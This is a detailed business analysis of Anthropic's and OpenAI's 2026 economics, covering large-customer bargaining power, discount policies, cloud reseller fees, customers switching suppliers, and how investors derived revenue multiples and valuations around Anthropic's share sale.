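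The premium that frontier companies earn at the expensive end of the market depends on how quickly they make new kinds of work possible and how long open models take to catch up. If that lag falls from 27 weeks to 13, each new capability earns a high price for about half as long, so the companies have to produce new capabilities about twice as fast to keep the same amount of premium work. Many firms stay with a closed model well after a cheaper one has caught up, which helps the frontier companies.

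Growth in demand has so far outweighed the business lost to open-weight models, at least at Anthropic. Its revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, although Kimi K3 was available for most of that time. But cheaper open models can soon do work that once required a frontier model. A firm can now move the coding tasks it gave GPT-5.5 before July to Ergo, which scores higher on Amazon's tests and costs a fifth as much for input and a tenth as much for output. No open model can yet replace Fable 5.2 on the longest tasks, most of which GPT-5.5 couldn't do either.

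## Large customers and cloud resellers as bargaining partners

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue in the first six months came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies have helped Anthropic grow quickly, but they can demand better terms, and several of them make AI models that compete with Claude.

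### Anthropic's five largest customers

Anthropic's five largest customers spent an average of about $1.7 billion each over the nine months, as much as 17,000 customers spending $100,000 each. Selling to one customer of that size takes far fewer salespeople than selling to 17,000 small ones, and the contract helps justify reserving more computing capacity. But Anthropic would lose much more revenue if that customer left than if a small one did, and most of its large customers have no long-term contract.

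Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did in 2025. Two unnamed companies each supplied 12% of its revenue that year, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, in which 龙 relays Reuters' account of the draft prospectus. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%. The number of customers spending over $10 million in twelve months rose from more than 100 in June to about 250 in September. Parekh takes the June figure from The Information.

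Sacra reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue. The top five therefore supplied 21%, or $3.6 billion, down from about 29% in the first half. If their share was the same in the first and second quarters, their spending grew by about 6% in the third quarter, while everyone else's grew by 64%. The published percentages are rounded, so growth for the top five could be anywhere from zero to about 15%.

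Some of Anthropic's biggest customers are trying to use Claude less, which may explain why their spending has nearly stopped growing. Parekh names Meta, Microsoft and the coding-agent maker Cognition as customers building their own alternatives. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) also describes the two companies' efforts to rely less on outside AI.

### What losing 5% of revenue would cost

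Anthropic's five largest customers each supplied an average of 5% of its revenue over the nine months. The table shows how losing a customer of that size would have affected operating profit in each of the last two quarters.

| Millions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 |
| Operating profit or loss | 974 | −567 |
| Revenue from a customer with a 5% share | 578 | 848 |
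| Result without the customer, with no costs saved | 396 | −1,415 |
| Result without the customer, with serving costs saved | 483 | −1,288 |

With its computing already under contract, Anthropic would have lost 59% of its second-quarter profit if the customer had left, and its third-quarter loss would have been two and a half times as large. Returning the machines that served the customer would have helped little, because serving costs are only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

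A shortage of capacity reduces the danger of losing a large customer. If other customers are waiting, Anthropic can sell them the capacity the departing customer used and may lose almost nothing.

The same figures show how a big customer can win a discount. Suppose a customer that provides 5% of third-quarter revenue demanded 30% off and threatened to leave. Agreeing would cost Anthropic $254 million a quarter, while losing the customer would cost $721 million, net of the savings from no longer serving it. Anthropic should agree if no one else finds out. But if its five largest customers all got the same discount, the total cost would be about $1.07 billion a quarter, more than the cost of losing that one customer. A seller with many large customers therefore has good reason to refuse, even when the threat to leave is real.

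### What large buyers negotiate

A large buyer usually promises to spend a minimum amount in exchange for lower prices. Software firms that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI told The Information that Anthropic's discount is around 15%. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as strict once customers use up the tokens they have bought. The discount ends, and the customer has to sign a new agreement or pay more. Parekh points out that losing a 15% discount raises the price by about 18%, for example from $0.85 to $1.00.

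OpenAI gives customers until the end of the following month to negotiate before it returns them to list prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically continue a discount until the contract ends, according to NPI Financial, which helps large companies negotiate software purchases.

Suppose a firm commits to spend $12 million in a calendar year at 15% off, but its developers use 50% more than planned. It reaches the limit at the end of August. The table shows what it would pay under each policy if it signed no new agreement.

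| After the limit | Cost, September to December | Average discount for the year |
|---|---|---|
| List price at once (Anthropic) | $7.1 million | 10% |
| Discount for one more month (OpenAI) | $6.8 million | 11% |
| Discount continues (typical cloud contract) | $6.0 million | 15% |

The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies is worth less than $300,000 to this firm. Time to negotiate may matter more, because a customer with a month's grace can compare offers, while one that has just lost its discount is under pressure to sign. One buyer told The Information that Anthropic starts calling and emailing "the second you hit the cap."

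Buyers can also ask for a price lock, which fixes the price per token for the length of the contract. This protects them from price rises, but it can be a bad deal when prices are falling. A firm that locked in 15% off the price of Opus 5 would pay $4.25 per million input tokens, while anyone can now buy the newer Opus 5.5 for $4. A percentage discount on the current list price would serve the firm better.

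When a customer reserves capacity, the supplier promises to keep enough machines available for it. A bank whose fraud checks must finish within seconds might pay for this even if it used the machines only half the time. The supplier gets steadier income, but in a shortage it cannot sell that capacity to someone who would pay more.

OpenAI offered DataCamp, which teaches data skills online, 40% off its models if DataCamp also replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An American bank doubled its ChatGPT seats to 500 and still paid roughly $40,000 a year, or less than $7 a seat each month, compared with a usual price of at least $20. OpenAI probably made that offer because the bank had begun moving some work to Claude.

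### How quickly customers switch

A firm that already uses two suppliers can move work between them without first negotiating a contract, passing a security review or training its staff, so its threat to leave is easy to believe.

In May, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work done by engineers at Rippling, a human-resources software company, and OpenAI's handled 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. By October, OpenAI's share had risen to 52% and Anthropic's had fallen to 18%. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to cut costs and found OpenAI cheaper. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, also replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as its main supplier within six months.

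Replit, which makes an app for building software, had planned to stay with Anthropic. But Anthropic would renew Replit's discount only if Replit promised to spend more, and OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit moved most of its spending to OpenAI. Changing the code took hours, and moving its products took a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating its earlier Anthropic contract.

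At this scale, switching pays for itself quickly. If 100 engineers each spent a week on the move, at $100 an hour, the work would cost Replit $400,000. A saving of $30 million a year would cover that in five days. A smaller firm that spends $1 million a year would save $300,000 a year with the same discount. If retesting its systems cost $500,000, the firm would need 20 months to recover the money, and by then a different model might be better or cheaper.

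Parekh argues that companies such as Replit, Cursor and Cognition switch first because they resell AI inside their own products. Their profit is the difference between what users pay them and what they pay for tokens, so a 30% discount on tokens can greatly increase that profit.

These examples probably exaggerate how often firms switch, since they come from reports about OpenAI winning customers, but broader evidence also suggests that firms are switching. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) describes spending data from more than 70,000 American companies that use Ramp's payment cards and bill-payment service. In these data, OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic by August, and the two were about level by late October.

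Ramp's data may understate Anthropic's sales, because a firm that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, and the payment may look like ordinary cloud spending. Neither Ramp's data nor the figures from Microsoft's Azure cloud show how many firms use several AI suppliers. The Azure figures count models, and one developer can supply several.

When a customer switches from Anthropic to OpenAI for a 30% discount, OpenAI gains only 70 cents for each dollar Anthropic loses. This may help explain why OpenAI's revenue stalled in October and November even as it won well-known customers. OpenAI has projected that its computing costs this year will exceed its revenue, so it may not be able to offer such large discounts for long. A buyer that builds its budget around them could face a sharp price increase when its contract ends.

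Customers can also save money without changing supplier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that some were choosing lower-cost alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. At current list prices, moving a job from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 halves the price per token, which saves more than the discounts many large buyers negotiate.

### The cloud providers' fees

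Cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48%, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Reuters estimated that in 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude they sold, or $351 million in total. *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026) describes a different arrangement with Amazon, in which Anthropic pays for the computing and then gives Amazon half of the remaining gross profit.

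The two accounts could both be right for 2025, when serving customers cost Anthropic far more than in 2026. If computing took $68 of a $100 sale, half of the remaining $32 would be $16. The two accounts give very different results at 2026 serving costs.

| A $100 sale of Claude in 2026 | Serving cost | Reseller's cut | Left for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $15 | $0 | $85 |
| Through a reseller that takes 16% of the price | $15 | $16 | $69 |
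| Through a reseller that takes half the gross profit | $15 | $42.50 | $42.50 |

The resellers' true cut is probably closer to 16% than to 42.5%. Anthropic told at least one business partner that its gross margin was around 75%, and the Financial Times reported a margin above 80% before partners took their share. If the resellers' cut explains the full gap between 85% and 75%, they keep about 21 cents of each dollar they sell. They keep less if the 75% also subtracts other costs.

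If a cloud provider keeps 20 cents of each dollar, selling through it is worthwhile for Anthropic only if at least 24% of those sales would not have happened otherwise. That seems likely, given how much easier it is for a large firm to add Claude to an existing cloud contract. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that the cloud providers' sales networks let it reach more customers than any single organisation could easily reach.

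### Partners that are also rivals

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, according to El Folio's *Amazon y Google invierten en Anthropic y ganan con su nube y Claude* (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, so Google must own at least 16%. Their influence over Anthropic may be smaller than these stakes suggest, because Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners."

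These stakes have been very profitable. In one quarter in the first half of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from its Anthropic investment than from its advertising business, according to Rijo. Google has promised Anthropic up to $30 billion more but can make the money conditional on revenue targets. Both companies therefore have reason to want Claude to sell well.

Google has a stronger reason to sell Gemini than Claude. Suppose it sells $100 of Claude and keeps $20 as its fee. After $15 in serving costs, $65 is left for Anthropic, and Google is entitled to 16% of that. Google gains about $30 in total, plus any profit on the computing. If it sold $100 of Gemini with the same serving costs, it would keep $85. Amazon faces a similar choice, but its own models are weaker, so a customer who can't get Claude from Amazon might go to another cloud provider.

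The providers can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and Anthropic warns that this could affect how much computing capacity they give it and how hard they promote Claude. According to a Wall Street Journal report that 張 cites, Anthropic has had trouble buying enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly regard it as a rival.

Anthropic's control over its customer relationships depends on how customers buy Claude. Amazon runs Bedrock, and 張 reports that Anthropic has been unhappy with how slowly Amazon's engineers added new Claude features there. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, so it can release features immediately and see how customers use them, but Amazon still collects the money. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60% of it was due to arrive through Amazon and Google. A dispute with either company could delay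 payments even from customers who were happy with Claude.

Anthropic's best protection is selling through all three large cloud providers. If Google promoted Gemini too aggressively, a customer could buy Claude from Amazon or directly from Anthropic. But Anthropic couldn't easily leave any of the three, because it has promised to buy computing from all of them, including at least $110 billion from Amazon by April 2036.

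### OpenAI's terms with Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI depends on partners that also compete with it. It pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant to businesses that might buy ChatGPT. Amazon sells OpenAI's models on Bedrock alongside Claude and Amazon's own models.

OpenAI's partners appear to keep at least 43% of what they collect, if accounting explains the whole gap between OpenAI's two run rates. They probably pay for computing out of that share, whereas the 16% to 21% that Anthropic's resellers take in fees excludes serving costs. Adding those costs brings Anthropic's figure to 31% to 36%, much closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI may still have the worse terms, perhaps because it agreed to some of them when it needed Microsoft's money and computing more than Microsoft needed its models.

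### Competing with customers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to software companies and also make applications that compete with those companies' products. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic's Claude for Legal entered its market, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cites.

Claude's legal plugins, which give it instructions and tools for legal work, appeared in May 2026 and come with ordinary paid plans. *Claude for Legal* (Hassid, 2026) describes a plugin that reads a confidentiality agreement, rates it green, yellow or red, and drafts the changes to request. In October, Anthropic announced more features for legal teams in *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026).

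Suppose a company like Spellbook charges each lawyer $100 a month and spends $15 of it on Claude. Anthropic keeps $12.75 of that after serving costs. If the lawyer cancels and does the same work on a $20 Claude plan, Anthropic keeps $17.75, a gain of $5. But if the software company responds by switching to OpenAI, Anthropic loses $12.75 for each lawyer who stays with the software company. About 72% of the lawyers would then have to move to Claude plans for Anthropic to break even.

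Selling to existing users alone might therefore not justify the conflict. But Anthropic can also sell its legal tools to people who have never paid for contract software, such as small-business owners who currently sign agreements without changing them.

Moving to OpenAI doesn't solve Spellbook's problem. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of its strongest model for law firms and legal software companies. Software companies such as Harvey and Legora can build their products on it, but law firms can also customise ChatGPT directly and may then need less specialist software. Microsoft followed in October, and Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026) counts it as the fourth AI giant to enter the legal market in five months. Spellbook may prefer to pay the rival that competes with it less directly, or OpenAI may have offered it a discount.

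Cursor faced the same conflict in coding and had already built its own model when SpaceX bought it in June for more than $60 billion. Since then, Cursor has moved work from Claude to OpenAI's models and SpaceX's Grok. SpaceX now owns one of Anthropic's biggest customers, develops a competing model, and rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

Anthropic would still have been worse off if it had left coding tools to its customers. Claude Code has become a large business, and it gave Anthropic direct relationships with developers who might otherwise have known Claude only as an option in Cursor, which can move its own users to Grok but not those who use Claude Code.

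## How investors turn revenue into a valuation

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors valued it at about 19 times its annualized revenue. OpenAI raised money that month at 25 times its annualized revenue, or 18 times if revenue is counted by Anthropic's method. Investors therefore put about the same value on a dollar of revenue at Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, as at OpenAI, which depends much more on consumers.

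### Revenue multiples

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual revenue or run rate. Investors often value a company by multiplying its revenue by the multiples of similar publicly traded companies. Before Anthropic's share sale, the companies considered for comparison included the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the software company Palantir, and SpaceX, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

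The choice of comparable company can greatly change a valuation. Palantir trades at 53 times its expected revenue for the year. Anthropic will have revenue of about $50 billion in 2026 if its fourth quarter merely matches its third, so Palantir's multiple would value Anthropic at about $2.7 trillion. But Palantir is one of the most expensive stocks on Wall Street, and its multiple may be too high.

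In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the finance professor Damodaran (2026) calls this method pricing, which means finding out what others pay for a similar company. He distinguishes it from valuing, which means estimating the cash a company will produce. He expected investors to price both Anthropic and OpenAI on measures such as run rate.

### How growth, margin, reinvestment and risk set the multiple

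A discounted cash flow model estimates a company's value from the cash it can eventually pay its owners. It discounts each future year's cash, as OpenAI now does with future revenue:

value = cash in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + cash in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the annual return that investors require, which is higher for riskier companies. If the cash grows at a steady rate g forever, the sum simplifies to:

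value = next year's cash ÷ (r − g)

The cash depends on revenue, on the after-tax profit margin m, and on how much of the profit the company has to reinvest. If new investments earn a return of q, growing at rate g uses up a share g/q of the profit. For example, a company whose investments return 20% a year must reinvest a fifth of its profit to grow by 4%. Dividing the value by this year's revenue gives the multiple for a company that grows steadily:

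steady multiple = m × (1 + g) × (1 − g/q) ÷ (r − g)

A young company grows much faster at first. Suppose its revenue grows at rate G for n years, and it pays its owners nothing during that time because all its cash goes into growth. Its multiple today is then:

multiple today = steady multiple × ((1 + G) ÷ (1 + r))ⁿ

A company with revenue of $10 billion that grows 50% a year for five years will reach $75.9 billion. If it then earns a 25% profit margin, reinvests a fifth of its profit and grows 4% a year, it will produce $15.8 billion of cash in the sixth year. If investors require a 12% annual return, the company will be worth $197 billion at the end of the fifth year ($15.8 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.04)), which is equivalent to $112 billion today, or 11.2 times current revenue.

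| Change to the example | Value today | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | $112 billion | 11.2 |
| Growth of 25% a year instead of 50% | $45 billion | 4.5 |
| Growth of 75% a year | $242 billion | 24.2 |
| Margin of 12.5% instead of 25% | $56 billion | 5.6 |
| Margin of 37.5% | $168 billion | 16.8 |
| Reinvesting 40% of profit instead of 20% | $84 billion | 8.4 |
| Required return of 15% instead of 12% | $71 billion | 7.1 |

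Growth has the largest effect because it compounds. Raising the growth rate by half more than doubles the value, while raising the margin by half increases the value by half. At a 25% margin, revenue would have to grow 68% a year for five years to justify a valuation of 20 times revenue. A company that started with Anthropic's $80 billion in revenue would then have more than $1 trillion.

Under the formula, business revenue justifies a higher multiple than consumer revenue only if it grows faster, leaves more profit, needs less investment or is less risky.

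Reinvestment and risk are especially hard to estimate for Anthropic. Damodaran points out that its accounts show little investment in computing so far, because most of the spending is in future commitments. On risk, he notes that nobody knows whether businesses would keep paying for AI agents in a recession. He gives Anthropic a bond rating of BB+, just below investment grade.

### Anthropic's valuation from March 2025 to December 2026

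| Date | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, funding round | $61.5 billion | About $1.65 billion | 37 |
| September 2025, funding round | $183 billion | About $5.5 billion | 33 |
| February 2026, funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| 18 November 2026, share sale at $83 | About $1.5 trillion | $80 billion | 19 |
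| 19 November, first-day close of $97.17 | About $1.75 trillion | $80 billion | 22 |
| 4 December, $114.44 in early trading | About $2.06 trillion | $80 billion | 26 |

The run rates for February and May 2026 come from PitchBook, which also puts the run rate at $1 billion in late 2024. The March 2025 figure assumes that the run rate grew steadily from that level, at the pace needed to produce the $1.16 billion of revenue Anthropic recognised in the first half of 2025. The September 2025 figure is that quarter's revenue multiplied by four. The last three rows use Sacra's estimate for the end of October. If revenue has kept growing 9% a month since then, the multiple on 4 December was closer to 24.

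Anthropic's valuations after the share sale are based on about 18 billion shares. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion when the shares traded at $122.14 on 3 December, and Open Magazine (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about that number.

Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and the share sale, while its revenue run rate rose about 48-fold. Revenue growth therefore accounts for the whole increase in valuation, and investors ended up paying about half as much for each dollar of revenue. Such a decline in the multiple is normal for a company that has already done much of its growing.

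Revenue multiples for private rounds are imprecise because investors agree on a price before a round closes, and revenue can grow substantially in between. Anthropic's run rate rose from $30 billion in April 2026 to $47 billion in late May. Its $965 billion valuation was about 21 times the May figure, but investors who agreed to that price using the April figure would have thought they were paying about 32 times revenue.

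A public share price has no such delay, but it moves for many other reasons. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their Nasdaq debut, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price fell to about $97 within half an hour (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). American share indexes were at seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

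The following week the shares fell below the offer price, to as low as $73.85, before recovering to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reports that the shares reached a record $124.17 on 4 December and then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning.

At those extremes, investors were paying 17 and 28 times the same $80 billion run rate, less than two weeks apart, with no new quarterly results in between. Some of the buying may have been unrelated to Anthropic's business, since the company joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December and funds that copy the index will have to buy the stock. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests this could push the price up further.

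### OpenAI's valuation in 2026

| Date | Valuation | Run rate, as OpenAI counts it | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, funding round | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| July, private resale of shares | $908 billion | About $29 billion | 31 |
| September, price sought | $1.4 trillion | $50 billion | 28 |
| November, price paid | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |

The March valuation includes the $122 billion OpenAI raised in that round, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). The $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in September excluded the new money. OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion to cover the delay after postponing its own share sale.

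Investors didn't accept that price. By 7 November, OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Ehsan, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The total had reached $15 billion by 12 November (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). But according to the Financial Times, the round was now for $20 billion, and OpenAI extended it in early December because it still hadn't raised the full amount (cited in Pritchard, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, 2026).

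An unfinished funding round is weaker evidence of value than a completed one. The investors who put in money thought OpenAI was worth at least $1.25 trillion, but too few others have joined them to complete the round. Those who invested in early November also may not have known that revenue had stopped growing.

### Rival estimates of what Anthropic is worth

| Estimate | Value | Main assumptions |
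|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, lowest case | $144 billion | Growth of 20% a year from 2028; margin rises to 20% over ten years |
| PitchBook, conditions for the May price | $965 billion | Revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030; free cash flow of 30% to 35% of revenue |
| New Constructs, middle case | $1.1 trillion | Growth of 36% a year |
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | Revenue near $1 trillion in 2036 |
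| New Constructs, conditions for $2 trillion | $2 trillion | Growth of 56% a year from 2028 to 2035; margin of 10% throughout |

PitchBook worked backwards from Anthropic's valuation and found that the company would need $120 billion to $135 billion of cash flow in 2030 to justify it, assuming that investors require a 12% return and that cash flow grows 3% a year after 2030. Under those assumptions, cash flow of $133 billion in 2030 would make the company worth $1.52 trillion at the end of that year ($133 billion × 1.03 ÷ 0.09), or about $967 billion four years earlier.

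PitchBook's own central forecast was lower than the price implied. It expected revenue of $250 billion to $350 billion in 2030, which would make the company worth $550 billion to $875 billion. If computing costs left a gross margin below 35%, the value would fall below $290 billion. By this measure, which subtracts all computing costs, Anthropic's margin was 42% in the third quarter, within the 40% to 50% that PitchBook required.

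Anthropic would need much more revenue to justify its share price now that the price has doubled. By PitchBook's method, a $2.06 trillion valuation requires revenue of roughly $740 billion to $960 billion in 2030, or growth of 74% to 86% a year from $80 billion. The method is deliberately cautious because it assumes fast growth ends in 2030. If Anthropic were still growing quickly then, less revenue would be enough to justify the valuation.

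New Constructs, a stock research firm, worked backwards in the same way to criticize the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic was reportedly seeking in October. Under the firm's assumptions, set out in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035 and an after-tax operating profit of $358 billion, twice Nvidia's current profit, to be worth $2 trillion. Revenue would have to grow 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and then 56% a year.

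Anthropic is on course to nearly reach the first of those growth rates, 1,000%. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so growing that much would bring it to $50.6 billion. It had recorded $33.2 billion by the end of September, and continuing at the third quarter's pace would bring the year's total to about $50 billion.

The revenue needed in 2035 is so large mainly because of the 10% margin. If Anthropic kept 30% of revenue as profit instead, it could earn the same $358 billion on $1.2 trillion of revenue, which would require growth of 36% a year from 2028. New Constructs doubts that higher margins are possible because it thinks open-weight models will hold prices down, so the disagreement is about pricing power.

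The $144 billion estimate is hard to accept even under its own assumptions, which have Anthropic earning $89 billion after tax in 2035. If annual profit stayed at that level forever and investors required a 12% annual return, those profits would be worth about $270 billion today. New Constructs must therefore be subtracting well over $100 billion for losses and investment before then, or requiring a much higher return.

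Damodaran's estimate of $1.48 trillion is close to the valuation investors paid in the share sale. It assumes revenue near $1 trillion in 2036, which requires growth of about 35% a year for ten years. If the company's value rose 10% a year and it paid out nothing to shareholders, it would be worth $3.8 trillion in 2036. With a quarter of revenue kept as profit, that would be 15 times profit, an ordinary multiple for a large company. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether revenue grows that fast.

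$1 trillion is small next to the potential market Anthropic described to investors, which it put at $30 trillion a year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting covered by Fortune (2026). That figure is what Anthropic would earn if it captured every possible sale, and it equals a quarter of the world's economic output. It shows that the size of the market wouldn't limit Anthropic's growth for a long time, but not that customers will choose Claude.

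### Whether such forecasts carry any information

Finance professor Phalippou (2026) argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* that nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to these outcomes. Discounting works for an electricity company because its cash flows are fairly predictable. In AI, the leading company can change within months, and the choice of inputs affects the valuation far more than the mathematics does.

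His main doubts concern who will keep the profits. Chip makers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers may capture much of the value, because a model developer has to keep buying from them to stay competitive. High development costs keep new companies out, but they don't protect Anthropic from its existing well-funded rivals. In March 2026, the four leading developers all scored around 1,500 on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, with only 22 points between first and fourth.

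Forecasts by professional investors support him. The investment firm Coatue showed prospective investors its projections for Anthropic in January 2026, in slides that Newcomer (2026) obtained for *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*. Coatue expected revenue of $18 billion in 2026 and a valuation of $1.995 trillion in 2030. Anthropic earned nearly $18 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its valuation passed the 2030 projection four years early.

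Coatue had good reason to study the company closely, since it co-led the $380 billion funding round the next month. According to AllMind's summary of the slides, Coatue forecast revenue of $200 billion and a valuation of $2.4 trillion in 2031, or 12 times revenue. The share price now implies roughly that valuation, but the company's revenue is less than half the forecast.

Phalippou still uses a simple calculation to show how much revenue a valuation requires. At 25 times profit, a $1.4 trillion valuation requires $56 billion of annual profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin, which is three and a half times Anthropic's run rate. The revenue required is actually higher, because investors want a return while they wait. If the profit took five years to arrive and investors required 12% a year, Anthropic would need nearly $500 billion of revenue.

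Even if no one can forecast the result, investors can use this sort of calculation to work out what they have to believe before buying into Anthropic at a $1.4 trillion valuation. It can't establish that the company is worth that much. Phalippou's objection is much stronger against a single estimate, such as $1.48 trillion, than against PitchBook's list of conditions.

Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* proposes a different method for young companies, based on real options, which are investments a company can make later but doesn't have to. A company that can wait to see whether demand grows before building a data centre is worth more than its expected cash flows alone, because it can avoid the worst outcomes. But Anthropic has given up much of this freedom by committing to $895 billion of computing, so option theory may justify a smaller premium than its supporters expect.

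### Comparing Anthropic's multiple with OpenAI's

OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion on a run rate of $50 billion, a multiple of 28, while Anthropic's investors had paid about 20 times revenue in May. Because Anthropic relies more on business customers, these headline figures suggest that investors don't value revenue more highly simply because it comes from businesses.

Most of this gap comes from accounting. Under Anthropic's gross method, OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, so the valuation it sought was 20 times revenue.

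Mills reported that investors had wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic, so OpenAI may have used Anthropic's multiple to set its price. Anthropic's May multiple of 20.5, applied to $70 billion, gives $1.435 trillion, almost exactly what OpenAI asked for.

A price sought also isn't a price paid. The $1.25 trillion that investors accepted is 18 times $70 billion. Comparing prices from the same period removes the distortion from timing:

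| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI, as reported | OpenAI, by Anthropic's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March, funding rounds | 27 | 34 | n/a |
| July, private resale of shares | 18 | 31 | 22 |
| November, share sale and funding round | 19 | 25 | 18 |
| 4 December, OpenAI's November price | 26 | 25 | 18 |

The July row uses resale prices that put Anthropic at $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $908 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). Almost nobody would sell Anthropic shares at that price, so its true multiple was probably higher than 18.

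These multiples all use valuations that include cash, which a buyer would get along with the business. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash before its share sale. If the sale raised another $100 billion, as Damodaran expected, investors valued the rest of the company at about $1.26 trillion, or 16 times revenue. Excluding cash would lower OpenAI's multiple too, but its cash balance isn't public.

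After these adjustments, neither company has a consistent premium. OpenAI's multiple was probably a little higher in July, the two were almost equal in November, and Anthropic's was much higher by December. However, the December comparison uses a constantly changing public share price for Anthropic and a private price for OpenAI agreed a month earlier. If OpenAI's shares traded publicly, their price would probably have moved as well.

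### Growth, margin or customer type

Current profit margins explain little of the pattern. According to GameBusiness.jp, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost 3 cents per dollar. Yet in November investors paid nearly the same multiple of revenue for both. They must have expected OpenAI's margins to improve greatly, or thought something else, such as its billion users, made up for its losses.

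Growth explains the multiples better, but not perfectly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues both grew by almost half in the third quarter, and their multiples were nearly equal in November. Then OpenAI's revenue stalled, it struggled to complete its funding round, and Anthropic's multiple rose above OpenAI's. But in the second quarter, OpenAI had grown only 18%, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), while Anthropic had grown 144%. Growth alone would suggest a much higher multiple for Anthropic in July, which it didn't have, though July prices came from a market with few sellers.

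Some analysts value business revenue more highly than consumer revenue. 凤凰网's *Anthropic的2万亿美元估值是怎么来的？* (2026) values Anthropic's API and enterprise revenue at 18 to 20 times its run rate and its consumer subscriptions at 12 to 15 times. But it gives subscriptions the lower multiple because it considers them the slowest-growing part of the company, so the difference depends on growth rather than customer type. Anthropic's accounts have since shown subscriptions growing about as fast as metered use.

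In June, PitchBook also rated Anthropic's revenue above OpenAI's, with overall quality scores of 8.2 and 4.8 out of 10, partly because it expected businesses to be more dependable customers. But it thought AI companies might earn a margin above 60% on light consumer subscribers and only 15% to 25% on heavy API customers. Business revenue isn't automatically more valuable, because it can bring lower margins, though Anthropic's accounts suggest PitchBook's estimate for API customers was too low.

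Even if investors did value business revenue more highly than consumer revenue, comparing Anthropic with OpenAI couldn't show it, because the difference between their multiples would be too small. Suppose business revenue is valued at 19 times and consumer revenue at 13.5 times, the midpoints of 凤凰网's ranges. Anthropic gets 80% of its revenue from businesses, so its multiple would be 17.9. OpenAI gets about two thirds by the same accounting method, so its multiple would be 17.1. Changes in Anthropic's share price have moved its multiple by more than ten times that 0.8 difference in under two weeks.

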